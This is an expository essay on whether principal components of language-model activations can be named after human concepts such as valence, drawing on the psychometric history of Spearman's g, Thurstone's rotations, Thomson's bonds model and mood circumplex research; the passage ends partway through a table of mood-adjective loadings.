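# Naming the principal components of neural network activations after human concepts

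## What a principal component is, and what naming one adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that summarises a large table of numbers by replacing its many columns with a few new variables, the principal components, which keep as much of the variation among the rows as possible. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling devised it in the early twentieth century, and scientists now use it in fields from palaeontology to meteorology. In recent years researchers have applied it to the internal numbers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. PCA gives a direction for each component and the percentage of the variation it accounts for. Researchers then usually look at which items lie at the two ends of a component and name it after a human concept, such as morality or valence, psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Psychologists have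 argued for a century about when such naming is justified.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their company, Anthropic, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over that word's stories and subtracted the average over all the words to get an "emotion vector". They then ran PCA on the 171 vectors. The first component (PC1) runs from words of fear and panic to words of joy and optimism, and it accounts for 26% of the variance. The researchers interpreted it as valence. They interpreted another leading component, which runs from serene words to angry and playful ones, as arousal, meaning how activated or calm an emotion is. PCA produced the ordering of the words along PC1 and the percentage of variance,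 and the researchers added the name "valence", which links PC1 to a concept with a long history in the study of people.

### From activations to components

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, the list is 4,608 numbers long, so each activation is a point in 4,608-dimensional space. A researcher collects many of these points in a table X, with one row per point and one column per dimension.

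Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard derivation. First comes centring: subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points has its middle at the origin. Next, compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of columns varies together:

S = XᵀX / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of rows and ᵀ marks the transpose. Now pick any direction w of length 1. The position of each row along it, its score, is an entry of Xw, and the variance of those scores is wᵀSw. PCA looks for the w that makes this variance as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of w held at 1, gives

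Sw = λw

A vector w that S stretches without turning is an eigenvector of S, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue, so Sw = λw. If w has length 1, multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ equals the variance of the scores along w. PC1 is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

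If w solves the equation, −w also solves it, so the sign of a component is arbitrary. In an example from Brunner's textbook chapter *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, PC1 of nine test scores and body measurements from 80 high school students correlates negatively with all nine, from −0.47 for a puzzle test to −0.91 for head circumference. Students with larger heads therefore tend to have lower PC1 scores, and flipping the sign would reverse this. Researchers choose which end of a valence component is positive. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the emotion-vector analysis on Gemma 2 27B and set the sign so that anchor words chosen in advance ("optimistic", "cheerful" and "happy") were on the positive side.

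Centring has a similar effect on the zero point. A score of zero means "average for these rows", which need not be emotionally neutral. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotion words fall on the negative half of PC1. Hollowell compared the positions with human valence ratings and traced this imbalance to the word list, since the words were no further to the negative side than their ratings would predict.

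### The rows are a choice

The researcher chooses what each row of the data represents. It can be the activation at a single token, or an average over thousands of tokens from texts that share an emotion, a role or a type of prompt. Averaging removes most of the differences in topic, syntax and wording between individual texts, so PCA on the averages finds the largest differences between the researcher's categories.

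The phrase "the first principal component of Gemma" has no meaning unless the rows are specified, because different rows can give different components. Hollowell used emotion words as rows for Gemma 2 27B and obtained a PC1 that orders the words by pleasantness. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had the same network, among others, play 275 roles such as "jester" and "consultant", and used the average activations for each role as a row. Their PC1 runs from bohemians, tricksters and bards to engineers and analysts, and they interpret it as similarity to the model's default Assistant character. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma, before any training as an assistant, but that does not explain the difference, since Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components when they fed their role-play texts to the base version. The two studies also used different layers,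 which may explain part of the difference.

A component's share of variance also applies only to the rows it was computed from. In the table of roles, between 4 and 19 components cover 70% of the variance, depending on the model. When Lu and colleagues measured those components on 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations.

Principal components of small tables need even more caution. *Under Pressure* (2026) compares seven emotional framings of a prompt, each represented by its difference from a calm framing. PC1 holds 59.5% of the variance, but seven points, once centred, can spread over at most six dimensions, so even in a table with no structure each component would hold a sixth on average. To test whether PC1 resembled valence, the study sorted five of the seven framings by hand into negative (pressure, threat, shame)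 and positive (curiosity, encouragement), and took the difference between the two group averages. This direction is nearly the same as PC1, with a cosine of 0.951 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction. But both directions come from the same few vectors, and the hand-made split could have other labels, such as coercive versus inviting. The evidence supports little more than the study's own description, a "valence-like split in this small condition set".

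### Rotation

Suppose a researcher keeps the first k components and writes their directions as the columns of a matrix W. The scores are then XW. Rotation means replacing these k axes with k others that span the same space. A rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, the identity, so it can be undone exactly:

XW = (XWR)Rᵀ

The rotated scores XWR contain everything the original scores did. Projected back into the activation space, the two versions give the same approximation to the data, because

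(XWR)(WR)ᵀ = XWRRᵀWᵀ = XWWᵀ

Rotating the axes changes how the variance is divided among them, but not the total variance or the distances between points. Jolliffe and Cadima write that rotation loses the "successive maximization", in which the first axis takes as much variance as one axis can, the second takes as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Only this rule distinguishes the PCA axes from infinitely many other sets that fit the data equally well. The rule is good for compressing data, but it isn't based on human concepts or on how the network computes.

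When two eigenvalues are equal, even this rule doesn't determine the axes, because every direction in the plane of the two components has the same variance. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the rule does determine the axes, but a small change in the rows can rotate them by a large angle.

Psychologists know this freedom mainly from factor analysis, a related method that people often confuse with PCA. The difference lies in which side of the equation the observed variables are on. A component is a weighted sum of the observed variables:

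c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

In factor analysis each observed variable is a weighted sum of unobserved factors, plus a part u unique to that variable:

xⱼ = lⱼ₁f₁ + … + lⱼₖfₖ + uⱼ

The weights l are the loadings. A factor is therefore, from the start, a hypothesis that an unobserved variable produces the correlations among the observed ones. A component can be computed from any table of data without such a hypothesis.

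A textbook chapter by Revelle, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, illustrates the contrast with artificial data. Six variables depend on a single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Factor analysis recovers those six numbers. The loadings on the first principal component are 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50. The first is too low and the other five are too high, because PCA also fits the variance unique to each variable. In a second example, with two factors, adding two variables changes the original variables' loadings on the components but not on the factors. So when the factor model is true, a factor depends less on the choice of variables than a component does.

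Factor analysis still allows the axes to be rotated without changing the fit. The same chapter analyses eight body measurements. Before rotation, the first factor looks like overall size and the second contrasts height with width. Rotating the axes by about 33 degrees turns these factors into "lankiness" and "stockiness". Both pairs account for 74.4% of the variance, split into 55.4% and 19.0% before rotation and 41.7% and 32.7% after it. Psychologists usually choose between such solutions by simple structure, the criterion that each variable should load on few factors, which here favours lankiness and stockiness. The fit cannot determine whether bodies "really" vary in size and shape or in lankiness and stockiness.

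A reader can interpret a factor of the body measurements from its loadings because the measurements have names. The 4,608 columns of a language model's activation table have no names, so researchers interpret a component from the rows at its two ends, and they chose those rows themselves.

### Starting from the name

A researcher can also work in the opposite direction: take a named scale on which people have rated the words, and ask which direction in activation space best predicts the ratings. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, do this with ridge regression. Let Z hold the emotion vectors' scores on the first k components, and let y hold the ratings, centred. Then

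β̂ = the β that minimises ‖Zβ − y‖² + γ‖β‖²

and the fitted direction is Wβ̂. The first term is the squared error of prediction. The second, whose weight γ the researcher sets, penalises large coefficients, which curbs overfitting when words are few and components many. With PCA the direction comes first and the name afterwards. Here the name is an input, so the fact that the resulting direction matches it is no discovery in itself. Any evidence has to come from how well the direction predicts ratings of other words, or from what it does in the network.

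### One plane, three word lists

Suppose four words are plotted with valence as x and arousal as y: "excited" at (1, 1), "serene" at (1, −1), "gloomy" at (−1, −1) and "furious" at (−1, 1). The mean is zero, the squares of x and of y each sum to 4, and the products xy sum to 0. The two eigenvalues are therefore equal, and every line through the origin carries exactly half the variance, so no direction is uniquely the first principal component. Software will still return a PC1, but its direction will depend on rounding or on details of the algorithm.

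Suppose we add "elated", a near-synonym of "excited", at (1, 1) and "dejected", a near-synonym of "gloomy", at (−1, −1). The sums of squares rise to 6 and 6, and the products sum to 2. PC1 lies along the diagonal from "gloomy" and "dejected" to "excited" and "elated", and accounts for 67% of the variance. A researcher who looked at the words at its ends might well call it enthusiasm.

Replacing those two words with "pleased" at (1, 0) and "displeased" at (−1, 0) gives sums of squares of 6 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the products sum to 0. PC1 then lies on the horizontal axis, accounts for 60% of the variance, and is named valence.

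| Words added to the four corners | Eigenvalues, times (n − 1) | PC1's share | Direction of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 and 4 | 50% | undetermined |
| elated (1, 1), dejected (−1, −1) | 8 and 4 | 67% | the diagonal |
| pleased (1, 0), displeased (−1, 0) | 6 and 4 | 60% | valence |

The four original words kept the same values, so the name depends on which words are in the list. It also depends on the scale of measurement. If all the arousal values in the first list were doubled, PC1 would become arousal and explain 80% of the variance.

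Checking human ratings afterwards gives only limited protection against a wrong name. In the second list, PC1 lies 45 degrees away from valence, yet its scores correlate at 0.82 with both valence and arousal. A researcher who checked only the valence ratings would see a strong correlation and stop there. Regression has the reverse problem. Without the penalty term, regression on the valence ratings fits perfectly and returns the valence axis for all three lists, but regression on "enthusiasm", defined as x + y, also fits perfectly and returns the diagonal.

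Something similar happened with real emotion vectors. In Hollowell's analysis of all 171 words, PC2 correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67, measured on the 45 words that had ratings from an older study. When Hollowell recomputed the PCA on those 45 words alone, PC2 no longer corresponded to arousal, probably because PC2 and PC3 hold nearly equal shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. PC1 holds 26.7%, about twice as much as PC2, and its interpretation as valence held when the set of words changed. A large gap between eigenvalues fixes an axis fairly firmly for a given kind of row, so not every name is as arbitrary as in the toy example, though the gap does not determine what to call the axis. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* notes that in people's reports of their moods, too, the selection of items largely determines whether the data favour particular axes.

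### What a researcher may mean by a name

"PC1 is valence" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

A component's name may be shorthand for a pattern, such as mostly pleasant words at one end and mostly unpleasant words at the other. Inspecting the component is enough to justify a name of this kind. When Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, all the loadings on PC1 have the same sign. They call the component "overall size", which describes the pattern without implying a hidden cause. Lu and colleagues likewise named their components by inspecting the roles along them, and printed question marks after their labels for the third one.

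The name may also be a prediction that words' positions along the component correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. A test of this is stricter if it uses words that weren't used to find the component and also checks how well other rating scales fit. Sofroniew and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between PC1 and human valence ratings on 45 words. This supports treating the name as much more than shorthand, but the result only concerns how the words are ordered, and the network might not use that ordering.

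A third meaning is that the network uses valence as a variable, so changing it would change what the model writes. Correlations cannot establish this, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry alone does not show that their directions correspond to the human concepts or affect behaviour. They therefore tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Even a successful steering experiment does not prove that the name is right, because a direction that mixes valence with something else would also change the output.

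Finally, a reader may take the name to mean that the network has a state that is pleasant or unpleasant, as a human mood is. None of the methods described so far provides direct evidence about this. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors causally influence Claude's outputs, including its stated preferences, so they use the term "functional emotions". They add that this does not imply any subjective experience.

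Reification is the error of treating a statistical summary as a real thing or a cause. It happens easily here because the same word is used for all four meanings. If a researcher labels one end of a list "valence" and writes a few pages later that "valence drives the model's answers", the second claim can look like the same finding.

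## General intelligence and the charge of reification

The best-known dispute over reification concerns general intelligence, or g, a factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, proposed it in 1904. His critics have argued ever since about whether g causes test scores or is only a convenient summary of them.

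### Spearman's single factor

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's marks and estimates of their intelligence with how finely they could distinguish tones, lights and weights. In his table for one preparatory school, every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Classics correlates at 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch discrimination and 0.63 with music. The other subjects' correlations fall in nearly the same order.

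A single factor would produce this regularity. If g is the only thing two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on g. For any four tests a, b, c and d, it follows that

r(a,b) × r(c,d) = r(a,d) × r(b,c)

because both sides are the product of the same four loadings. Spearman and his students later made this their standard test for a single factor, under the name of the tetrad criterion. For classics, French, mathematics and music, the two sides are 0.83 × 0.51 and 0.63 × 0.67, which both come to 0.42. The remaining way of pairing the four subjects gives 0.40.

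Spearman also corrected for errors of measurement. In a village school, estimates of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The estimates of intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.55, and the sensory tests with each other at 0.25. With measures that noisy, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about √(0.55 × 0.25) = 0.37. Spearman concluded that what the estimates of intelligence had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common. He attributed the correlations among dissimilar abilities to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allowed for more than one cause, and he declined to discuss what the function was. He later suggested that it was a kind of mental energy.

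### Thurstone turns the axes

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone accepted the positive correlations and agreed that they justified postulating a common factor of intelligence, but he thought they did not show which factor it was. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, pointed out that researchers can assemble several sets of tests that each satisfy the tetrad criterion, then find that a mixture of tests from different sets fails it. Each set has its own "g", and the statistics cannot determine which one should be called general intelligence.

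Thurstone demonstrated the problem using twenty tests that William Brown had offered as support for Spearman. He needed two factors to explain the correlations, and the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had taken the perceptual cluster to represent g and treated the rest as a special verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster g and treat the rest as a special perceptual ability.

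A small artificial table makes the choice of axes concrete. Four tests, two verbal and two spatial, have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Mazes | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reading | 0.58 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mazes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Puzzles | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1 |

One factor is not enough, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about twice 0.40 × 0.40. Two uncorrelated factors fit exactly, and they still fit after a rotation of 45 degrees:

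| | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal (rotated) | Spatial (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Mazes | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Puzzles | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products recovers their correlation. For vocabulary and mazes, the unrotated factors give 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.40, and the rotated ones give 0.71 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.71 = 0.40. The unrotated factors describe people as differing mainly in general ability, while the rotated ones describe them as having separate verbal and spatial abilities, with every test drawing on both. For this table, PCA always returns the general axis first, with 59.5% of the variance.

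Thurstone preferred rotated axes. He pictured the tests as lying inside a cone, with the fundamental abilities along its edge and g as the line through its middle, "a fictitious central intellective factor" useful for rough description. He preferred the edge for reasons that came from outside the correlations. A general axis forces some negative loadings onto the other factors, and he found negative abilities hard to interpret. He also hoped that geneticists would find independent inherited elements that matched his axes. He later called such factors primary mental abilities, and tested his methods on measurements of boxes, where he knew the right answer.

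He was more confident about the clusters than about any axes, because tests that lie close together stay close together under rotation. If the factors are allowed to correlate, each axis can pass straight through its own cluster. In the table above, each test then loads 0.76 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.69. That correlation needs explaining, and a higher-order factor on which verbal and spatial ability both load 0.83 would explain it. This higher-order factor is g, which had disappeared in one of the rotations.

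### A strong first factor with no single cause

Rotation concerns the choice among factors. A separate question is whether a factor that fits the data corresponds to any single cause. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor.

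In Thomson's sampling model, the mind has a large number of independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds of equal importance, and a test score is the sum of the bonds it uses. Test A uses 64 bonds picked at random, and test B uses 36. On average they have about 23 bonds in common, so their correlation is about

23 / √(64 × 36) = 0.48

More generally, tests that use proportions p and q of the bonds correlate on average at √p × √q. This is Spearman's rule with √p in place of the loading on g. If tests C and D use 25 and 16 bonds, the four tests correlate as though they had loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a single factor. The philosopher Kent Johnson uses the same loadings to illustrate a common cause in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014). Factor analysis cannot show whether the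 correlations come from his single common cause or from Thomson's hundred independent ones.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, relay three objections to the sampling model from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though they should use few bonds. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while forward and backward digit span, which seem closely related, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the model predicts general impairment. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, adds that Thomson disavowed the model as a literal account of the mind, and argues that the model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point.

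These objections count against bonds as a theory of the brain, but they do less to defend Spearman's inference, because a counterexample only has to be possible to show that the correlations don't imply a single cause. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on fitting the bonds model, reports that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

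Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, and illustrated it with lakes. A survey might find that lakes with clean water also have more plants and more kinds of fish, and a factor analysis might return a general factor of lake quality. Few biologists would look for a single substance that produces this factor, since the parts of an ecosystem affect each other. The mutualism model treats mental processes the same way. For instance, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

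In the model, process i has a level xᵢ that grows over time:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The sum runs over all the other processes j. The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the ceiling the process would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it receives from process j. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each simulated person gets a separate random ceiling for every process, so a high ceiling for memory carries no information about the ceiling for reasoning. With 16 processes and every Mᵢⱼ set to 0.05, the solution is

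xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2T) / 1.05

where T is the sum of that person's 16 ceilings. Because T enters every process, the processes correlate. If each ceiling has a variance of 1, then Kᵢ + 0.2T has a variance of 2.04, and any two such sums have a covariance of 1.04, so the correlation is 1.04/2.04 = 0.51.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people under each of three conditions. When each ability had an independent ceiling and the abilities did not help each other grow, the correlations between abilities were near zero. When the ceilings correlated at 0.5, as they would if a general resource set them all, a single factor fitted the data even without mutual help. A single factor also fitted when the ceilings were independent but the abilities helped each other grow, and the correlations were again close to 0.5. In both of the last two cases, PCA would give a PC1 with a little over half the variance.

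T is only a sum of unrelated quantities, though a defender of g might say that it is the general factor. One person may have a high T because of exceptional memory, and another because of exceptional language or because none of their ceilings is low. Under this model, a search for the gene or brain property that is T would find nothing.

### Gould's charge and the replies

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the dispute famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). *Reify This* (Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht, The Ideas Letter, 2026) summarises his case. Gould argued that Spearman and his successor Cyril Burt had "a Platonic belief" in the unity of intelligence. In his account, they calculated a summary of the correlations among tests, treated it as a thing inside people's heads, and then used it to explain the correlations. This let them argue that differences in intelligence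 were inborn and that social inequality was natural. Gould also popularised the argument from rotation, which holds that if Thurstone's axes fit as well as Spearman's, there is no special reason to think g exists.

The charge of circularity is sound. If researchers define g by the correlations among mental tests, it cannot explain those correlations without independent evidence. The argument is weaker where the essay points out that anyone can collect data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews and derive a principal component. If those four measures were unrelated, each component would hold about a quarter of the variance, and there would be no reason for all the weights on PC1 to share a sign. The positive correlations among mental tests are a robust finding about people, not a product of PCA, and any theory of intelligence has to account for them.

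John B. Carroll rejected Gould's treatment of factor analysis in a 1995 retrospective review. Carroll was a leading proponent of the hierarchical view, in which tests load on group factors such as verbal or spatial ability, and the group factors load on g. This partly answers the argument from rotation, since Thurstone's abilities and Spearman's g can both appear in one model. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a "wide consensus" on this hierarchy. But the hierarchy does not establish that g is a cause. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated four groups of processes, with stronger mutual help within groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), and a model with four group factors and a general factor fitted the data well.

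Defenders of g also point to its stability and predictive power. An article in The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80, and that differences in intelligence are important predictors of how people's lives turn out. These findings rule out the idea that the scores are noise or an accident of one set of tests, but they don't show that the scores measure one thing. Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, gives an example of a scale that predicts well without measuring one thing. It uses ten questionnaire items about household activities, five that women report more often, such as ironing, and five that men report more often, such as changing fuses. The two sets are almost uncorrelated. A scale made from either set alone correlates with gender at 0.52 or 0.56, but a scale that combines them correlates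 at 0.74, even though a general factor accounts for only 15% of the combined scale's variance.

Revelle also analysed 19 body measurements from the US Air Force and found a hierarchy much like the one found in mental tests, with a general factor of "size" at the top, though nobody thinks size causes the length of an arm.

### Components, factors and common causes

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom makes a more precise objection than Gould's. A principal component is calculated from the test scores, so saying that it causes them is like saying that the total on a bill causes the prices of the items. Borsboom's example is personality research, in which psychologists extracted five components from questionnaires and then described them as biological tendencies that cause behaviour. Such a causal claim needs at least a model in which latent (unobserved) variables produce the answers, and such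 a model can fail. When psychologists tested one with five factors, it fitted poorly, and some of them blamed the method of testing. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) apply the same reasoning to intelligence in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. They argue that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in the genes or the brain is useless.

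The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks this kind of scepticism goes too far. In the Replication Index blog post *Attack on the Pseudometricians*, he argues that latent variables are variables nobody has observed directly, and that many of them are plainly real. For example, when two partners separately report how often they had sex last month, their answers correlate at only about 0.6, although the true number is the same for both. The true frequency causes both reports, rather than one report causing the other, and each report adds its own error.

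Schimmack's post also describes how researchers can check whether a factor is named correctly. An earlier study had found two factors in people's ratings of six emotions and labelled them positive and negative affect. Payne and Schimmack repeated the study and added direct questions about pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The answers supported interpreting the factors as valence. Schimmack mainly criticizes an earlier article by Borsboom and colleagues on latent variables, so his argument does not refute the point about components. He agrees that statistics alone cannot establish whether a broad trait such as extraversion exists.

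Johnson's position lies between the two. He treats factor analysis as an inference from correlations to a common cause, but the data do not fully determine that cause. In his example, four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 determine only about 74% of the variance in the factor. Infinitely many candidates for the factor fit the data equally well, and two of them may correlate at only 0.48. This problem is separate from rotation and remains even when there is just one factor. Johnson denies that it makes the factor a fiction, because dropping the undetermined part means giving up an empirical claim that may be true.

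PCA avoids the problem because it computes each person's score exactly from the data, but this also means that a component cannot be the common cause posited in factor analysis. A researcher who reports exact component scores and then says the component produced the data claims more than either method can support.

### From test scores to the inside of a network

Some researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with language models in place of pupils and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of school subjects. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. In a 2025 analysis by the group, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, PC1 accounts for about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. PC2 explains barely more variance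 than a component of random data would. The author first interpreted PC2 from the benchmarks, the columns of the data, as "good at agentic tasks" (those where a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer) but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The name "Claudiness" came from the models, the rows of the data, after a colleague said "it's Claude" and the five models with the highest PC2 scores were all versions of Claude. The author considers two explanations for PC1, a "deep" one in which a single ability governs performance on everything, and a "contingent" one in which developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same scores, which is Thomson's point again. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the link to Spearman explicit with 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. General progress in the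 field over those years could also produce a strong first component.

*Reify This* brings Gould's charge against interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside models. Its main target is an Anthropic experiment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as combinations of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active on text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a fixed value and asked Claude what it was, Claude answered that it was the bridge. The researchers also had Claude write labels for millions of other features from examples. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht call this "automated reification", because a language model now does the interpreting that psychologists once did by hand. They quote poor labels from later work by other researchers,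 such as "numeric values and related words" for a sentence about Homer and an epic journey.

The comparison holds for the labelling. An autoencoder, like PCA, finds directions but doesn't name them, and a label that fits a few striking examples may not fit the rest. The essay describes the autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis, but it is closer to Thurstone's method than to Spearman's. It is trained to describe each activation with few features, a criterion much like Thurstone's simple structure. It also produces a very large number of features, with no general factor like g above them.

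The comparison with g fails on intervention, where the evidence for g was weakest. Spearman had only test scores, and the rival explanations predict the same correlations between scores but different results from an intervention. In the mutualism model with 16 processes, raising one process's ceiling by 1 raises that process by 1.14 and every other process by 0.19. In Spearman's model, improving the part of an ability that is specific to one test leaves the other tests unchanged. Nobody can adjust a person's g and leave everything else alone, but researchers can change a direction in a network's activations and run the network again, as they did in the Golden Gate experiment. The essay calls that experiment cherry-picked, which is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about millions of other features, but it doesn't invalidate the result for this one.

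Borsboom's objection is also somewhat weaker for a neural network. Researchers calculate a component of test scores after pupils finish the test, so it cannot affect their answers. But a network computes its next layer from its activations, so moving them along the direction of a component can change what the model writes.

Thurstone's problem is harder to solve. Suppose that adding a "verbal" direction to the activations changes a model's output in one way and adding a "spatial" direction changes it in another. For small changes the effects roughly add up, so the "general" direction halfway between them will usually have an effect too. Showing that PC1 affects the output therefore doesn't show that the network uses that axis in preference to a rotated one. Researchers would also have to test the rotated directions and compare what each one changes and leaves unchanged.

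## Mood: one plane with two rival sets of named axes

Psychologists who study mood also faced Thurstone's problem of choosing between rotations. Many came to agree that two dimensions capture most of what people's mood reports have in common, but they disagreed about where to draw the axes in that plane and what to call them. One camp named the axes valence and arousal, while the other rotated them by about 45 degrees and named them positive and negative affect. A researcher who names the leading components of a language model's emotion vectors faces the same choice.

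### Russell's circle

In 1980 most psychologists thought that moods varied along six to twelve separate dimensions, such as sadness, tension and elation. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed instead that mood words lie around a circle. Pleasure is at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, displeasure at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and relaxation at 315. The horizontal axis is valence and the vertical axis is arousal. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled first drawing the circle on a chalkboard as a student assistant, from intuition alone.

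He tested the circle on 28 words. In one study, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories and then arranged the categories in a circle, and ten produced exactly the order he had predicted. In another, 34 students grouped the words by similarity, and a scaling program placed similar words close together. He also plotted the words by how people rated their pleasantness and arousal. Each of these three maps accounted for 94% or 95% of the variance in the others. But the statistic he used lets the axes of one map combine freely to match those of another, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the shared plane than for any particular pair of axes.

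Russell then asked 343 students to describe their current moods. The first two principal components of the 28 words accounted for 45.8% of the variance, and the words again formed a rough circle. When he kept five components and rotated them, the first ran from happy to sad and the second from tense to relaxed. He labelled the other three "sleepy", "angry" and "alarmed". The names therefore depended on both the number of components he kept and the angle of the axes.

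He also pointed out that rotating his two axes by 45 degrees gives one axis from depression to excitement and another from contentment to distress. He called such descriptions "complementary, not contradictory".

### The same plane at 45 degrees

David Watson and Auke Tellegen built on Russell's circle in 1985 but drew their main axes along its diagonals. Positive affect runs from sluggish and dull to active and enthusiastic, and negative affect runs from calm to distressed and fearful. If V is valence and A is arousal, on equal scales, then

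P = (V + A) / √2 and N = (A − V) / √2

The conversion also works in reverse:

V = (P − N) / √2 and A = (P + N) / √2

The online notes to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book How Emotions Are Made point out that researchers can convert any such pair of axes into valence and arousal. That doesn't make valence and arousal special, because the same formulas convert them into positive and negative affect.

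The "positive affect" and "negative affect" axes are at right angles, though their names sound like opposites. Positive affect (P) also doesn't cover every pleasant feeling, despite its name. Contentment, at 315 degrees, has V = 0.71 and A = −0.71, so its score on P is zero. *A premature consensus* (Rafaeli and Revelle, 2006) reports that Watson and Tellegen later changed the names to positive and negative *activation*.

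The psychologist Robert Thayer used nearly the same diagonals and called them energetic arousal (from tired to energetic) and tense arousal (from calm to tense). Russell described Thayer's axes as approximate rotations of his own. Psychologists have therefore given nearly the same direction two names, one for a kind of pleasant feeling and the other for a kind of arousal.

### Ten adjectives, three pairs of axes

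The lecture slides in the Personality Project's *Psychometric Theory* contain a factor analysis of 3,748 people's answers to ten mood adjectives. The first two pairs of columns below come from the slides, with the sign of the first factor reversed for easier reading. Rotating the second pair by another 45 degrees gives the third.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Energetic | Tense | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
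| Energetic | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lively | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Happy | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| At ease | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.64 | −0.35 |
| Calm | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Sleepy | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Tired | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
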